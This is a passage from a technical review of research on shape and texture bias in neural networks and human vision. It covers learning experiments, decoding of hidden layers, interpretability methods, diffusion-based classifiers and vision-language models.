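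Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but they differed in how often they chose by shape on the laboratory photographs, with a mean of 62.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Ritter and colleagues call this variation large, though 4.9 points is only two or three trials out of 50. Shape choices and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.15), so it was not possible to tell from accuracy which copy favoured shape more.

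### Learning the shape bias from a few examples

ImageNet has over a thousand photographs for most of its labels, while a toddler develops a shape bias with a vocabulary of perhaps 50 to 100 object words. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, therefore asked how little training a network needs to develop one. They modelled their experiments on a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, who taught 17-month-old children four invented names in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Objects with the same name always had the same shape but differed in colour and material. By the end, the children applied other new names to objects of the same shape, while a control group without the sessions did not.

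Feinman and Lake first trained a small network to name objects by shape. Its input had 20 binary numbers each for shape, colour and texture. In the test, the network had to match an unfamiliar object to one of three others: one with the same shape, one with the same colour and one with the same texture. Before training, it chose the shape match 35 per cent of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it did so 80 per cent of the time.

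Learning from pictures took more data. A small convolutional network chose the shape match in 75 per cent of trials after seeing six examples of each of eight categories. When the names depended on colour instead, it chose the colour match in 73 per cent of trials after three examples of each of two categories. Feinman and Lake point out that one pixel can reveal an object's colour, while its shape depends on many. This fits the finding that networks learn colour when either attribute would identify the category.

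These experiments show that a network can quickly acquire a shape bias and apply it to new objects when shape is the only reliable attribute in training. They didn't test whether it would do so when texture also predicts the names.

### A closer match to the children's test

Tartaglini and colleagues returned to shape and texture with a test closer to the one used with children. Each trial had an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The model's choice was whichever of the two images produced internal responses more similar to those it had to the anchor. Every trial counted, unlike in the usual shape bias score.

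With the original conflict images, the standard ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2 per cent of trials. Tartaglini and colleagues then faded the background texture towards white in steps, because the toys in the children's test have texture only on their own surfaces. Every model chose shape more often as the background faded. When it was completely white, the standard ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than texture, the vision transformers chose shape in 70 to 80 per cent of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels chose it in nearly all trials.

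Part of this increase could come from overlap between the images. The anchor and the shape match came from the same source picture, so their outlines were identical and in the same place. Even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly favoured shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and every model still chose shape more often than texture. But the outlines were still identical, so the test did not require a model to recognise that two different cats have the same kind of shape.

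The last experiment combined 16 new shapes with 16 new textures, which brought it closest to the children's test. The models chose shape less often than with familiar objects, and some favoured texture when the objects were large. With objects in random positions, an untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance, while the version trained on ImageNet chose shape more often. Training on ImageNet therefore increased this network's preference for shape on new objects, although the same kind of network classifies the original conflict images by texture.

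The white background used in testing accounts for much of the change. But the test measures only how similar the network's internal responses are. The network hasn't learned a new category, so it isn't extending one the way a child does when calling a second object a dax.

### People and networks learning the same categories

Malhotra and colleagues gave adults and networks the same new categories to learn. Each image contained 30 to 55 coloured patches, grouped into five horizontal or vertical segments. The arrangement of the segments was the shape, and each of the five categories had its own. A second cue also identified the category, and it differed between tasks:

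- a patch of a particular colour at a particular location
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

For each version of each task, 25 people took part online. In each training trial, they saw an image for one second, chose one of five categories and were told whether they were right. They took a test without feedback after each of five blocks of 60 training trials. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 2,000 of the new images. The network's results are averages over ten runs.

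The tests used four kinds of image, and the pattern of correct answers shows which cue a learner uses. For the conflict images, an answer counts as correct if it matches the category of the shape.

| Test image | Learner uses shape | Learner uses the other cue | Learner uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | high | high | high |
| Cues conflict | high | low | medium |
| Shape only | high | low | high |
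| Other cue only | low | high | high |

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner with no initial preference would do. Their statistical model counts how often each cue value appears with each category and uses those counts to estimate the most probable category for a new image. It learned both cues in every task.

In the first version of each of the four tasks, shape and one other cue both predicted the category perfectly. When the other cue was a single patch, the colour of a segment or the size of a patch, people used shape. With only the other cue present, they got 20 to 24 per cent right, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the other cue was the colour of the whole figure, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour, and hardly anyone used both. The network favoured the other cue over shape in all four tasks.

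In the second version, the shape appeared in only 80 per cent of the training images, and the other cue appeared in all of them. People still used shape in the first three tasks, and scored 18 to 24 per cent when they had only the other, more predictive cue. In the colour task, 7 people used shape and 18 used colour. The difference from the first version is small enough to be chance, since each version had only 25 people. The network now relied almost entirely on the more predictive cue.

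The two-weight rule produces a similar shift. If shape is missing from 20 per cent of the images, the first updates make the total for a conflict image proportional to $0.8 - a^2$ instead of $1 - a^2$. The other cue then determines the category if $a$ is above about 0.89, even if it is the weaker signal. Later training lowers this threshold further, because errors are larger on the images without shape and increase only the other cue's weight.

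### Keeping a preference for shape

Malhotra and colleagues repeated the tasks with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, because a network that starts with a preference for shape might behave more like people. When both cues predicted the category perfectly, this network used shape more than the ordinary one did, and in some tasks it used both cues. It followed the non-shape cue when that cue was more predictive than shape.

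This happened even when they froze 49 of the 50 layers and trained only the last one. The frozen layers must still have contained information about the other cues, because the last layer can only reweight what it receives. So training on stylised images had changed which information the network used, but had not removed the rest.

The five-layer network of Hermann and Lampinen preferred an easier cue to a more reliable one, so networks don't always choose the most predictive cue. In the tasks of Malhotra and colleagues, the ordinary network already favoured the non-shape cue when both cues were equally reliable, so its preference for that cue when it was more predictive could reflect ease of learning, predictive value or both. The network trained on stylised images gives stronger evidence that predictive value matters, because it relied less on shape when shape became less reliable.

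The human results also need qualifying, because people may have been unable to learn some of the cues. In a further experiment, the images had no consistent shape, and ten people tried to learn each of the other cues alone. They scored 98.7 per cent with the colour of the whole figure and 52.4 per cent with patch size. They scored only 21.5 per cent with segment colour and 17.5 per cent with the single patch, both no better than guessing. The network learned all four cues.

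People probably failed with the patch and the segment because they had to remember several colours or positions and compare them across many trials. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the failure, since people in a pilot study could remember the position of a single patch and point to it with an error of about a quarter of its width. Not noticing the cue doesn't explain it either, because new participants still failed when Malhotra and colleagues told them what to look for, gave them three seconds for each image and offered a larger reward.

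In the patch and segment tasks, people could not have learned the other cue, so their use of shape is weaker evidence of a preference. Patch size provides better evidence, because people could partly learn it when it was the only cue but ignored it when shape was also available. Patch size is also the cue most like a texture, since it is a statistic that stays much the same across the figure. Colour was the easiest cue to learn, and about half the participants stopped relying on shape when colour was available.

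### Whether people learn the preference for shape

On one account, people learn from experience to favour shape. Many of the nouns that children learn first refer to objects of similar shape, and the toddlers in the 2002 study developed the bias after only seven weeks of practice with such names. Children also adjust to the kind of object. Jones, Smith and Landau found in 1991 that when a new object has eyes, three-year-olds extend its name to things that match it in both shape and texture, which would be odd if the visual system always ranked shape first. The network experiments support this account because they show that training can produce a shape bias in a system that starts without one.

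Malhotra and colleagues favour the other account, in which much of people's preference for shape comes from limits on human vision, memory and attention. They argue that a preference learned only from the environment should change when the environment changes. Their networks' preferences did change, while people kept using shape even when another cue was more reliable.

Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a lifetime of experience in which shape may have been the most useful cue. A strong preference from that experience could persist through 300 trials and look like a built-in limit. The networks had far more opportunity to change, because they went through their 2,000 images repeatedly until they stopped improving. The researchers accept that some people might switch to patch size with much more practice. But the difference was already present early on, when the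 networks followed the non-shape cue from the beginning of training and people followed shape from the first test.

The results without shape are the best evidence that people are limited in some way. People failed to learn the colour of a segment even when no shape was available and they knew what to look for, and experience with shape can't directly explain this. But the limit seems to be on how many details people can remember and compare, which doesn't by itself favour shape over texture. It would make people rely on any cue they can take in as a whole, including colour.

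The two accounts answer partly different questions, since the studies of children concern how the preference for shape arises and the experiments with adults concern why it persists. A person could learn in childhood that names follow shape and later keep to shape because other cues take too much effort to test. Standard networks can imitate the childhood learning, but nothing comparable to that effort kept the frozen ResNet-50 relying on shape once another cue worked better.

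## Shape information in the hidden layers of networks that answer by texture

The frozen layers of Malhotra and colleagues' shape-favouring ResNet-50 still contained information about other cues. Similarly, when an ordinary network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, its hidden layers, the layers between the image and the answer, may still contain information about the cat's outline.

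### What a decoder finds in AlexNet and ResNet-50

Hermann and Lampinen used decoding on artificial images, and Hermann and colleagues used it on the original conflict images. For each layer they tested in a frozen network trained on ImageNet, they trained one linear classifier, or decoder, to predict the shape class and another to predict the texture class. With 16 classes, chance accuracy is 6.25 per cent.

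A decoder that beats chance shows that the layer contains shape information, but not that the network uses it. The decoder learns its own weights, which may differ from the network's. Suppose a hidden layer holds the two numbers $s$ and $t$ from the rule for cats and elephants. A decoder with a weight of 1 for $s$ and 0 for $t$ classifies every shape correctly. If the network's own last step weights them 0.1 and 0.9, its answers still follow texture.

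The table compares what a decoder could find in the last convolutional layer of two networks with the answers those networks gave. Both networks were trained on centre crops.

| Network | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Network's shape answers | Network's texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture in every convolutional layer, yet the network gave more texture answers than shape answers. ResNet-50 answered with the shape class for fewer than one image in six, although a decoder could identify that class for two in three.

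The 77.9 per cent probably overstates how well AlexNet represents shape categories. For each test, Hermann and colleagues held out one of the ten source photographs for every shape class and one of the three for every texture class. The test sets contained about 40 per cent of the images, which is the share that uses at least one held-out source ($1 - 0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.4$). By this arithmetic, only about a quarter of the test images had an unfamiliar shape source, while five sixths had an unfamiliar texture source. The shape decoder could therefore often succeed by recognising an outline from its training images, while the texture decoder could rely on a familiar texture less often.

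Chance is also a low standard, since even an untrained network passes on some of this information, as Hermann and Lampinen's baseline showed.

Neither problem affects the comparison between layers as much. In AlexNet's last layers, which are fully connected (each unit receives input from the whole previous layer), shape became harder to decode and texture became easier. In ResNet-50, shape decoding accuracy fell at the final pooling step. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

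The two losses probably have different causes. Training adjusts the weights in AlexNet's fully connected layers, so the network has learned to pass on less shape information. ResNet-50's final pooling has no weights and averages each filter's responses over all positions, so it would discard layout information whatever the network had learned.

Shape can also be easy to decode while having little effect on a layer's overall pattern of activity, because a decoder can give a large weight to a weak signal. The nearest-neighbour test described earlier does not reweight signals. It finds the five conflict images with activations most similar to a given image's and checks whether they share its shape or texture. When Hermann and colleagues excluded images that came from the same source pictures, the neighbours in an ordinary ResNet-50 matched in texture for 60.5 per cent of images and in shape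 for 4.3 per cent. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the figures were 12.6 and 10.2 per cent.

### Estimating how many neurons carry each attribute

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a layer's capacity encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They repainted each photograph of a single object in five textures, then paired images that showed the same photograph in two textures and images that showed different objects in the same texture. A neuron that encodes shape should respond similarly to both images in the first kind of pair, and one that encodes texture should do so in the second.

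For each neuron $i$, they calculated the correlation $\rho_i$ between its responses to the first and second pictures across many pairs. If the responses follow a bell curve, the correlation sets a minimum for the information that the two responses share:

$\text{MI}_i \geq -\tfrac{1}{2} \log(1 - \rho_i^2)$

A correlation of 0.2 gives at least 0.02 units of shared information, and a correlation of 0.8 gives at least 0.51. Islam and colleagues added up the correlations for shape and for texture, then used the totals and a fixed baseline to divide the layer's 2,048 neurons into shares for shape, texture and a remainder. The results are therefore estimates, not counts of neurons that carry only one attribute.

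| Network | Training images | Shape neurons | Texture neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50 | Both, then ImageNet again | 376 | 640 |

The ranking makes sense, since the method assigns more shape neurons to networks with a higher shape bias and fewer to networks that see only small patches. The absolute numbers are less informative. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches can't detect an object's silhouette, but the method still assigns it 276 shape neurons, only 73 fewer than ResNet-50's 349. The formula that divides up the neurons always gives each attribute a positive share, and two repainted copies of one photograph share their background and small contours as well as the object's silhouette. Islam and colleagues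 acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on their settings and recommend comparing networks instead.

In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the share of neurons assigned to shape rose from 12.5 per cent in the first of five stages to 17.0 per cent in the last, while the share assigned to texture fell from 42.2 to 33.8 per cent. Training on Stylized-ImageNet hardly changed the shares in the first three stages but raised the shape share in the last to 26.2 per cent. This fits the idea that a shape preference comes mostly from changes to the later layers.

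Measurements of AlexNet independently support the late loss of shape that Hermann and colleagues found. The network's shape share rose from 17.0 per cent in the first layer to 21.7 at the last pooling step. It then fell to 18.0 per cent in the second fully connected layer, while the texture share rose from 23.8 to 30.6. In an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the shape share was slightly higher at the end than at the last pooling step.

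### Recovering an object's outline

Islam and colleagues also tested whether a frozen network's activations contain the object's silhouette. They trained a small read-out network of one or three convolutional layers to mark which pixels belonged to the object. The score is the area where the marked and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, so 100 per cent is a perfect match. A second read-out also had to name the class of each pixel.

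With three-layer read-outs, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8 per cent on silhouettes and 61.6 per cent on classes. Training the whole network for the task raised these scores only to 82.2 and 68.1 per cent. An untrained ResNet-50 scored 58.0 per cent on silhouettes and 6.0 per cent on classes, so the image and the read-out account for much of the silhouette score.

An object's silhouette was available earlier in the network than its class. A one-layer read-out scored 70.8 per cent on silhouettes from the fourth stage and 70.6 from the fifth, while its score on classes rose from 33.9 to 50.9. Silhouette information also appeared early in training. After 10 of 90 passes through the data, the read-out reached 77.1 per cent, compared with 79.4 at the end. Islam and colleagues describe this as 97 per cent of the final score, but the untrained network already scored 58.0, so the gain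 by then was about 89 per cent of the total improvement.

A read-out can recover a silhouette from a network that doesn't represent shape as such. If the network only detected fur at each position, the read-out could outline a cat by marking the furry positions. On repainted photographs, where object and background have the same texture, the ImageNet network's silhouette score was 45.7 per cent, compared with 60.3 for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Part of that gap may arise because the ImageNet network wasn't trained on such images, but the result is what we would expect if texture had helped the read-out find the outline.

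The stylised network's activations did not always yield a complete silhouette either. In one example, the network correctly classified a repainted bird, but the read-out recovered only part of the bird's outline. This agrees with the evidence from rearranged silhouettes and visual anagrams that a network can give the shape answer without using the whole shape.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches

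Line drawings can also help locate where shape stops affecting a network's answer, because they keep an object's contours but lose most of its surface detail. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, prepared 42 objects in three forms: a photograph without its background, a line drawing that closely followed the photograph, and a much simpler sketch. An online group of 480 people named nearly all of them correctly. VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, did well on the photographs and poorly on the drawings and sketches.

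The researchers then compared the network's activations using representational similarity analysis. For each layer, they measured how much the activations differed between the two photographs in each of 861 pairs of objects. They did the same for the drawings and checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order. For example, if photographs of a hammer and a saw produce similar activations but photographs of a hammer and a rabbit do not, the drawings should show the same pattern.

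In the middle layers, the patterns for photographs and drawings were surprisingly similar, but the similarity dropped sharply after the fourth of the network's five pooling steps. The similarity between photographs and sketches was weaker throughout but changed in much the same way. Drawings and sketches instead became more alike towards the end of the network, probably because neither has a photographic surface.

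A version of VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet showed much the same pattern in the early and middle layers, but it kept more of the similarity between photographs and drawings in the late layers and recognised drawings better. So texture preference seems to affect mainly the late layers here, as in the neuron estimates.

Singer and colleagues then froze the ordinary VGG-16 up to the fourth pooling step and retrained the rest on about 50 drawings for each ImageNet class. The retrained network recognised drawings about as well as photographs, though it still failed on sketches. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the middle layers already contained enough information to classify drawings. But the retrained part included three convolutional layers and the fully connected ones, so it may have learned new combinations of contours. The original network's failure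 on drawings suggests that it was not using the information in its middle layers in this way.

### Texture-like responses in the visual cortex

People sort objects by shape, but Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that their visual cortex does not represent objects mainly by shape. People readily notice rearranged parts in an object, but not in a texture. Jagadeesh and Gardner showed people photographs of objects and synthetic images with similar visual features in scrambled positions, and measured their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow.

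Jagadeesh and Gardner focused on brain regions that respond selectively to particular categories, which many researchers consider the basis of object recognition. Activity in these regions distinguished between categories, but not between a photograph and its scrambled version. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to how features were arranged. The researchers conclude that these brain regions supply complex, texture-like features that many tasks can use.

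A texture-like code can coexist with shape-based behaviour because behaviour also depends on what the rest of the brain does with the features. People can see how features are arranged, so the brain must represent their arrangement somewhere. Jagadeesh's doctoral thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), proposes that attention transforms the texture-like features into a form better suited to perceiving objects, and that perception draws on different visual regions depending on the task.

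Functional MRI averages over many neurons, so it could miss information about arrangement at a finer scale. Electrode recordings in monkeys avoid this problem. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports responses from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, to new objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The researchers could decode both shape and texture from the responses, but texture more accurately. When they matched images by neural response, the matches favored texture over shape about as strongly as those made by artificial networks. They infer that shape-based perception needs further processing, perhaps in later regions.

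Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, add that the preference can change within a fraction of a second. They used two image generators, one that tends to make texture-like patterns and one that makes realistic objects. A program repeatedly altered the generated images to increase the firing of neurons in macaques. The table shows how often this succeeded in three areas, from the earliest stage of the visual cortex to the latest tested.

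| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the last area, texture images produced stronger responses than object images from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and object images produced stronger responses from about 110 milliseconds. Units in convolutional networks responded more strongly to images from the texture generator in every layer, including the last. This suggests that one thing the networks lack is processing that continues over time.

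The late response to objects isn't clear evidence of global shape. Wang and Ponce compared the two images guided by a single neuron's responses and found that they looked different overall but shared small features, such as a curved edge that formed a bird's neck in one of them. The generators also differ in architecture and training, so "texture" and "object" only roughly describe the difference between them.

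A system with features that group images by texture need not answer by texture, since people seem to have similar features at a late stage of vision. The difference between people and networks may lie largely in how later processing uses those features.

### Testing whether a decision uses a feature

The difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses also matters for interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs. A researcher might find a unit that responds to ears, or a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of units) that tracks the outline of a cat. Either finding would show that the network represents something a person would recognise. To find out whether the label "cat" depends on that feature, the researcher has to change it inside the network and see whether the label changes.

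One method is removal. If $h$ is the list of activations in a layer and $v$ is a direction of length 1 that tracks shape, then

$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$

leaves everything in $h$ except the part along $v$. The rest of the network then processes $h'$ as usual. Another method is to swap in the shape value from a different image and keep everything else. The two methods can give different results, as the rule with weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.9 for texture shows for an ordinary photograph of a cat.

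| Change to the hidden values | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | cat |
| Remove shape | +0.9 | cat |
| Remove texture | +0.1 | cat |
| Swap in an elephant's shape | +0.8 | cat |
| Swap in an elephant's texture | −0.8 | elephant |

Removing either attribute leaves the answer unchanged because the other is enough, so removal alone could suggest that the network uses neither. Swapping shows that texture determines the answer. Both methods have further problems in a real network, where other directions may carry the same information and the edited activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. It therefore helps to remove an equal number of other features and compare the effects.

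Islam and colleagues made such a comparison, but tested their read-outs rather than the network's own class answers. In the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, silencing the 300 neurons most specific to shape lowered the class score from 53.7 to 25.8 per cent. Silencing the 300 most specific to texture lowered it to 27.9, and silencing 300 of the remaining neurons lowered it to 30.1, so most of the drop came from losing 300 neurons of any kind.

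They also report that removing shape neurons hurt the stylised network more than the one trained on ImageNet, and infer that it relies on them more. Judging by the starting scores, though, the stylised network seems to have had a three-layer read-out and the other a one-layer read-out, so the networks differed in read-out as well as training. Doshi and colleagues came closer to the test that is needed when they restricted attention in DINOv2 and measured the effect on the model's answers.

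Removing single neurons is also a blunt method, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to find cleaner features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. For activations $a$, it computes

$z = \text{TopK}(W(a - b)), \qquad \hat{a} = zD$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each row of $D$ is one feature, and training makes the rebuilt activations $\hat{a}$ as close to $a$ as possible. If feature $k$ responds to curved outlines, a researcher can remove it by subtracting $z_k D_k$ from the activations.

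Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one shared list of features on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They found features common to all three models for colours, textures, basic shapes, parts and whole objects. A shared feature for curves, like successful decoding, shows that the models represent curves, and it gives researchers something specific to remove or swap.

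*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests whether individual sparse autoencoder features affect a model's output. The researchers strengthen one feature at a time in the part of an image generator that reads the written prompt, then check whether the pictures change as expected. However, these features come from words, not from the shape or texture of an image.

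*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) adds a branch to a ResNet that penalises the use of texture during training. On conflict images, the complete model had a texture bias of 29.7 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for a version without the branch. When the shapes were unfamiliar, the biases were 40.5 and 73.4 per cent. Yet the complete model named the shape correctly for only 29.8 per cent of the images with familiar shapes, so reducing the influence of texture did not make it reliable at recognising shape. The comparison shows that a texture penalty changes what a network learns. To show which features an already trained network relies on, researchers would have to edit that network while leaving its other weights unchanged.

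## Larger models, image generators and models trained with language

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. Developers have since trained much larger networks on hundreds of millions or billions of images, often with captions, and some of these models choose shape on the conflict images as often as people do. A network could match people on this test because it sorts images much as they do, but blurring the test images can also produce a match.

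### Larger networks and larger collections

Many of the larger networks are vision transformers. The attention step in each block updates every patch's description with a weighted sum of information from all the patches, giving more weight to those whose descriptions match well. An ear can therefore affect the description of a distant paw in the first block, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect the two.

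Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including the original conflict images. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks, but no network matched people. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their 22-billion-parameter transformer set a record for human-like shape bias. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, put its shape bias at 87 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a smaller transformer trained on 14 million images. The larger network was trained on nearly 300 times as many images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

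Scores in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) suggest that neither is enough. The researchers tested several CLIP networks, which learn from 400 million captioned images and classify a picture by finding the written label that matches it best. The shares of shape and texture answers in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Network | Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
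|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 15.0% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Captions (CLIP) | 14.9% | 56.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Captions (CLIP) | 50.1% | 33.7% | 59.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Captions, then ImageNet labels | 26.6% | 56.2% | 32.1% |

Training with captions and extra data did not raise the shape bias of ResNet-50. The transformer trained on captions gave the shape class for half of the images, so its higher shape bias doesn't come only from giving fewer texture answers. Further training on ImageNet labels nearly halved the transformer's shape bias, although its size stayed the same. Part of this drop may come from taking the answer from class scores instead of comparing the image with written labels. In a related family of models, a network with 5 billion parameters had a shape bias of 66 per cent, and one with 8 billion had a shape bias of 58 per cent.

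Language may help more in other set-ups, as the shift towards shape in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* suggests.

Other tests suggest that some large models use shape more like people do. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled small patches of images, a CLIP transformer lost about as little accuracy as people did. SigLIP did far better than ResNet-50 on the visual anagrams.

### Classifying with an image generator

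The highest shape biases belong to models built to make pictures. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, like the generator behind the visual anagrams. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, proposed a way to get a label from such a model. For the cat with elephant skin, it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount of noise to the image.
2. Give the model a description such as "A bad photo of a cat" and have it estimate what the image looked like without the noise.
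3. Measure the squared difference between this estimate and the original image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other labels, using the same noisy image.
5. Start again with new noise several times, add up the errors for each label, and choose the label with the smallest total.

If $x$ is the original image, $x_t$ the copy with noise level $t$, and $\hat{x}$ the model's estimate, the method chooses the label $y$ with the smallest average value of

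$w_t \, \lVert x - \hat{x}(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2$

The weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes errors at low noise levels count more. It is 0.50 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.03 at a level of 0.5. A small error means the image is fairly probable under that description, so if every label is equally likely beforehand, the label with the smallest error is approximately the most probable one.

Jaini and colleagues used this method on the conflict images and measured a shape bias of 99 per cent for Imagen and 93 per cent for Stable Diffusion. Parti, a generator that builds an image piece by piece and can calculate the image's probability directly, scored 92 per cent. Individual people scored between 92 and 99 per cent.

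### Why generators favour shape

The diffusion models usually removed the conflicting texture when they reconstructed an image. Jaini and colleagues suggest that learning to remove noise makes a model depend on large structures, because noise hides fine patterns first. Across 60 models, those more accurate on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.59.

Training a ResNet-50 on images with this kind of noise raised its shape bias from 21 to 57 per cent. Adding the noise to the test images too raised it to 78 per cent but lowered the model's average accuracy on the 17 altered sets from 0.57 to 0.43. The second increase may therefore come more from fewer texture answers than from better use of shape.

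Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, propose a simpler cause. Imagen works with images only 64 pixels wide, so the 224-pixel test images lose much of their fine detail before classification. The team tested this explanation on a transformer from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with a shape bias of 60 per cent. Shrinking the test images to 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised its shape bias to 91 per cent. Blurring them raised it to 96 per cent, the human average, without any retraining.

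Losing fine detail is therefore enough to produce a human-like score, but it probably doesn't explain the scores of all three generators. Jaini and colleagues gave Parti images 256 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion images 512 pixels wide, and both still scored above 90 per cent, though Stable Diffusion compresses images internally, which may remove some detail.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training goal while keeping the architecture and data the same. Their networks estimate the joint probability of an image $x$ and a label $y$, which splits into two parts:

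$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$

The first part trains a network to choose the right label for an image, and the second trains it to assign high probability to images like those in the training set. Raising the setting $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 shifts the emphasis from the first part to the second.

Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, and the best mixed networks reached almost 70 per cent. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain that a network may need only a patch of texture to choose a label, but an image is probable only if its parts fit together. They disregard the score at $\alpha = 1$, where the network receives no training in categories. The experiment is good evidence that generative training contributes to shape bias, though these networks still had much less of it than Imagen and people.

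Blur may also affect the human score. Wolff and colleagues argue that human vision filters out fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, and that their best blur roughly matches this filtering. Brief viewing could therefore explain some of people's preference for shape in the laboratory, but probably not most of it, because people recognised nearly all the plain texture photographs in the 2018 experiments.

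### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder, often a CLIP network, and gives the result and a question to a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the conflict images and asked, "Which option best describes the image?", followed by the 16 categories. In a separate test, they asked for a short description and used another program to find the closest category.

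The average shape bias was 61.6 per cent for the multiple-choice question and 63.9 per cent for the descriptions. Multiple-choice scores ranged from 47.9 per cent for GPT-4V to 73.8 per cent for a version of InstructBLIP. GPT-4V refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, and its score excludes those images. Models with larger language components did not consistently have a stronger shape bias.

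Most of the models had a higher shape bias than a widely used CLIP encoder, which scored roughly 60 per cent, and Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adding language changes how a model uses visual cues. Their comparison of each model with its own encoder gives only limited support for a general shift towards shape. Five of the 11 models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points, and only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. The encoder therefore seems to determine most of a model's shape bias, though the language model can shift it either way.

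### How much the question changes the answer

The researchers then asked the models to "identify the primary shape" or "identify the primary texture" in the image. They also had a second language model search for more effective wordings. It repeatedly suggested a question, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and tried again.

InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68 per cent with the neutral question. Other wordings lowered it to 49 per cent or raised it to 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers searched for these wordings on the same images they used for the final measurement, so the range might be narrower on new ones. Altering the images had a much larger effect. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had a shape bias of 59 per cent on the ordinary conflict images, up to 89.5 per cent after the researchers added noise, and 8.4 per cent after they shuffled small patches.

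Suppose that, in the weighted rule, the neutral question gives shape a weight of 0.6 and texture a weight of 0.4, and a question about texture changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The answer for the cat with elephant skin changes from "cat" to "elephant". An ordinary photograph of a cat keeps its label, because its shape and texture both match "cat" and the total is still 1. A shape bias score therefore depends on the question as well as the model, and a single score can't establish that the category "cat" is based on shape.

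The category may still have a stable basis even though the answers change with the wording. A question about the primary texture differs from a question about what the picture shows, and someone who answers "elephant" to the first has not changed their view of what a cat is. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that people's shape bias also fell, from 96 to about 70 per cent, when participants in the 2018 experiment were told to ignore shape. Answers to the neutral question are better evidence about the category, while answers to the other wordings show that the model can still use texture. Even with the wording that shifted answers most towards texture, about half of InternVL's counted answers followed shape.

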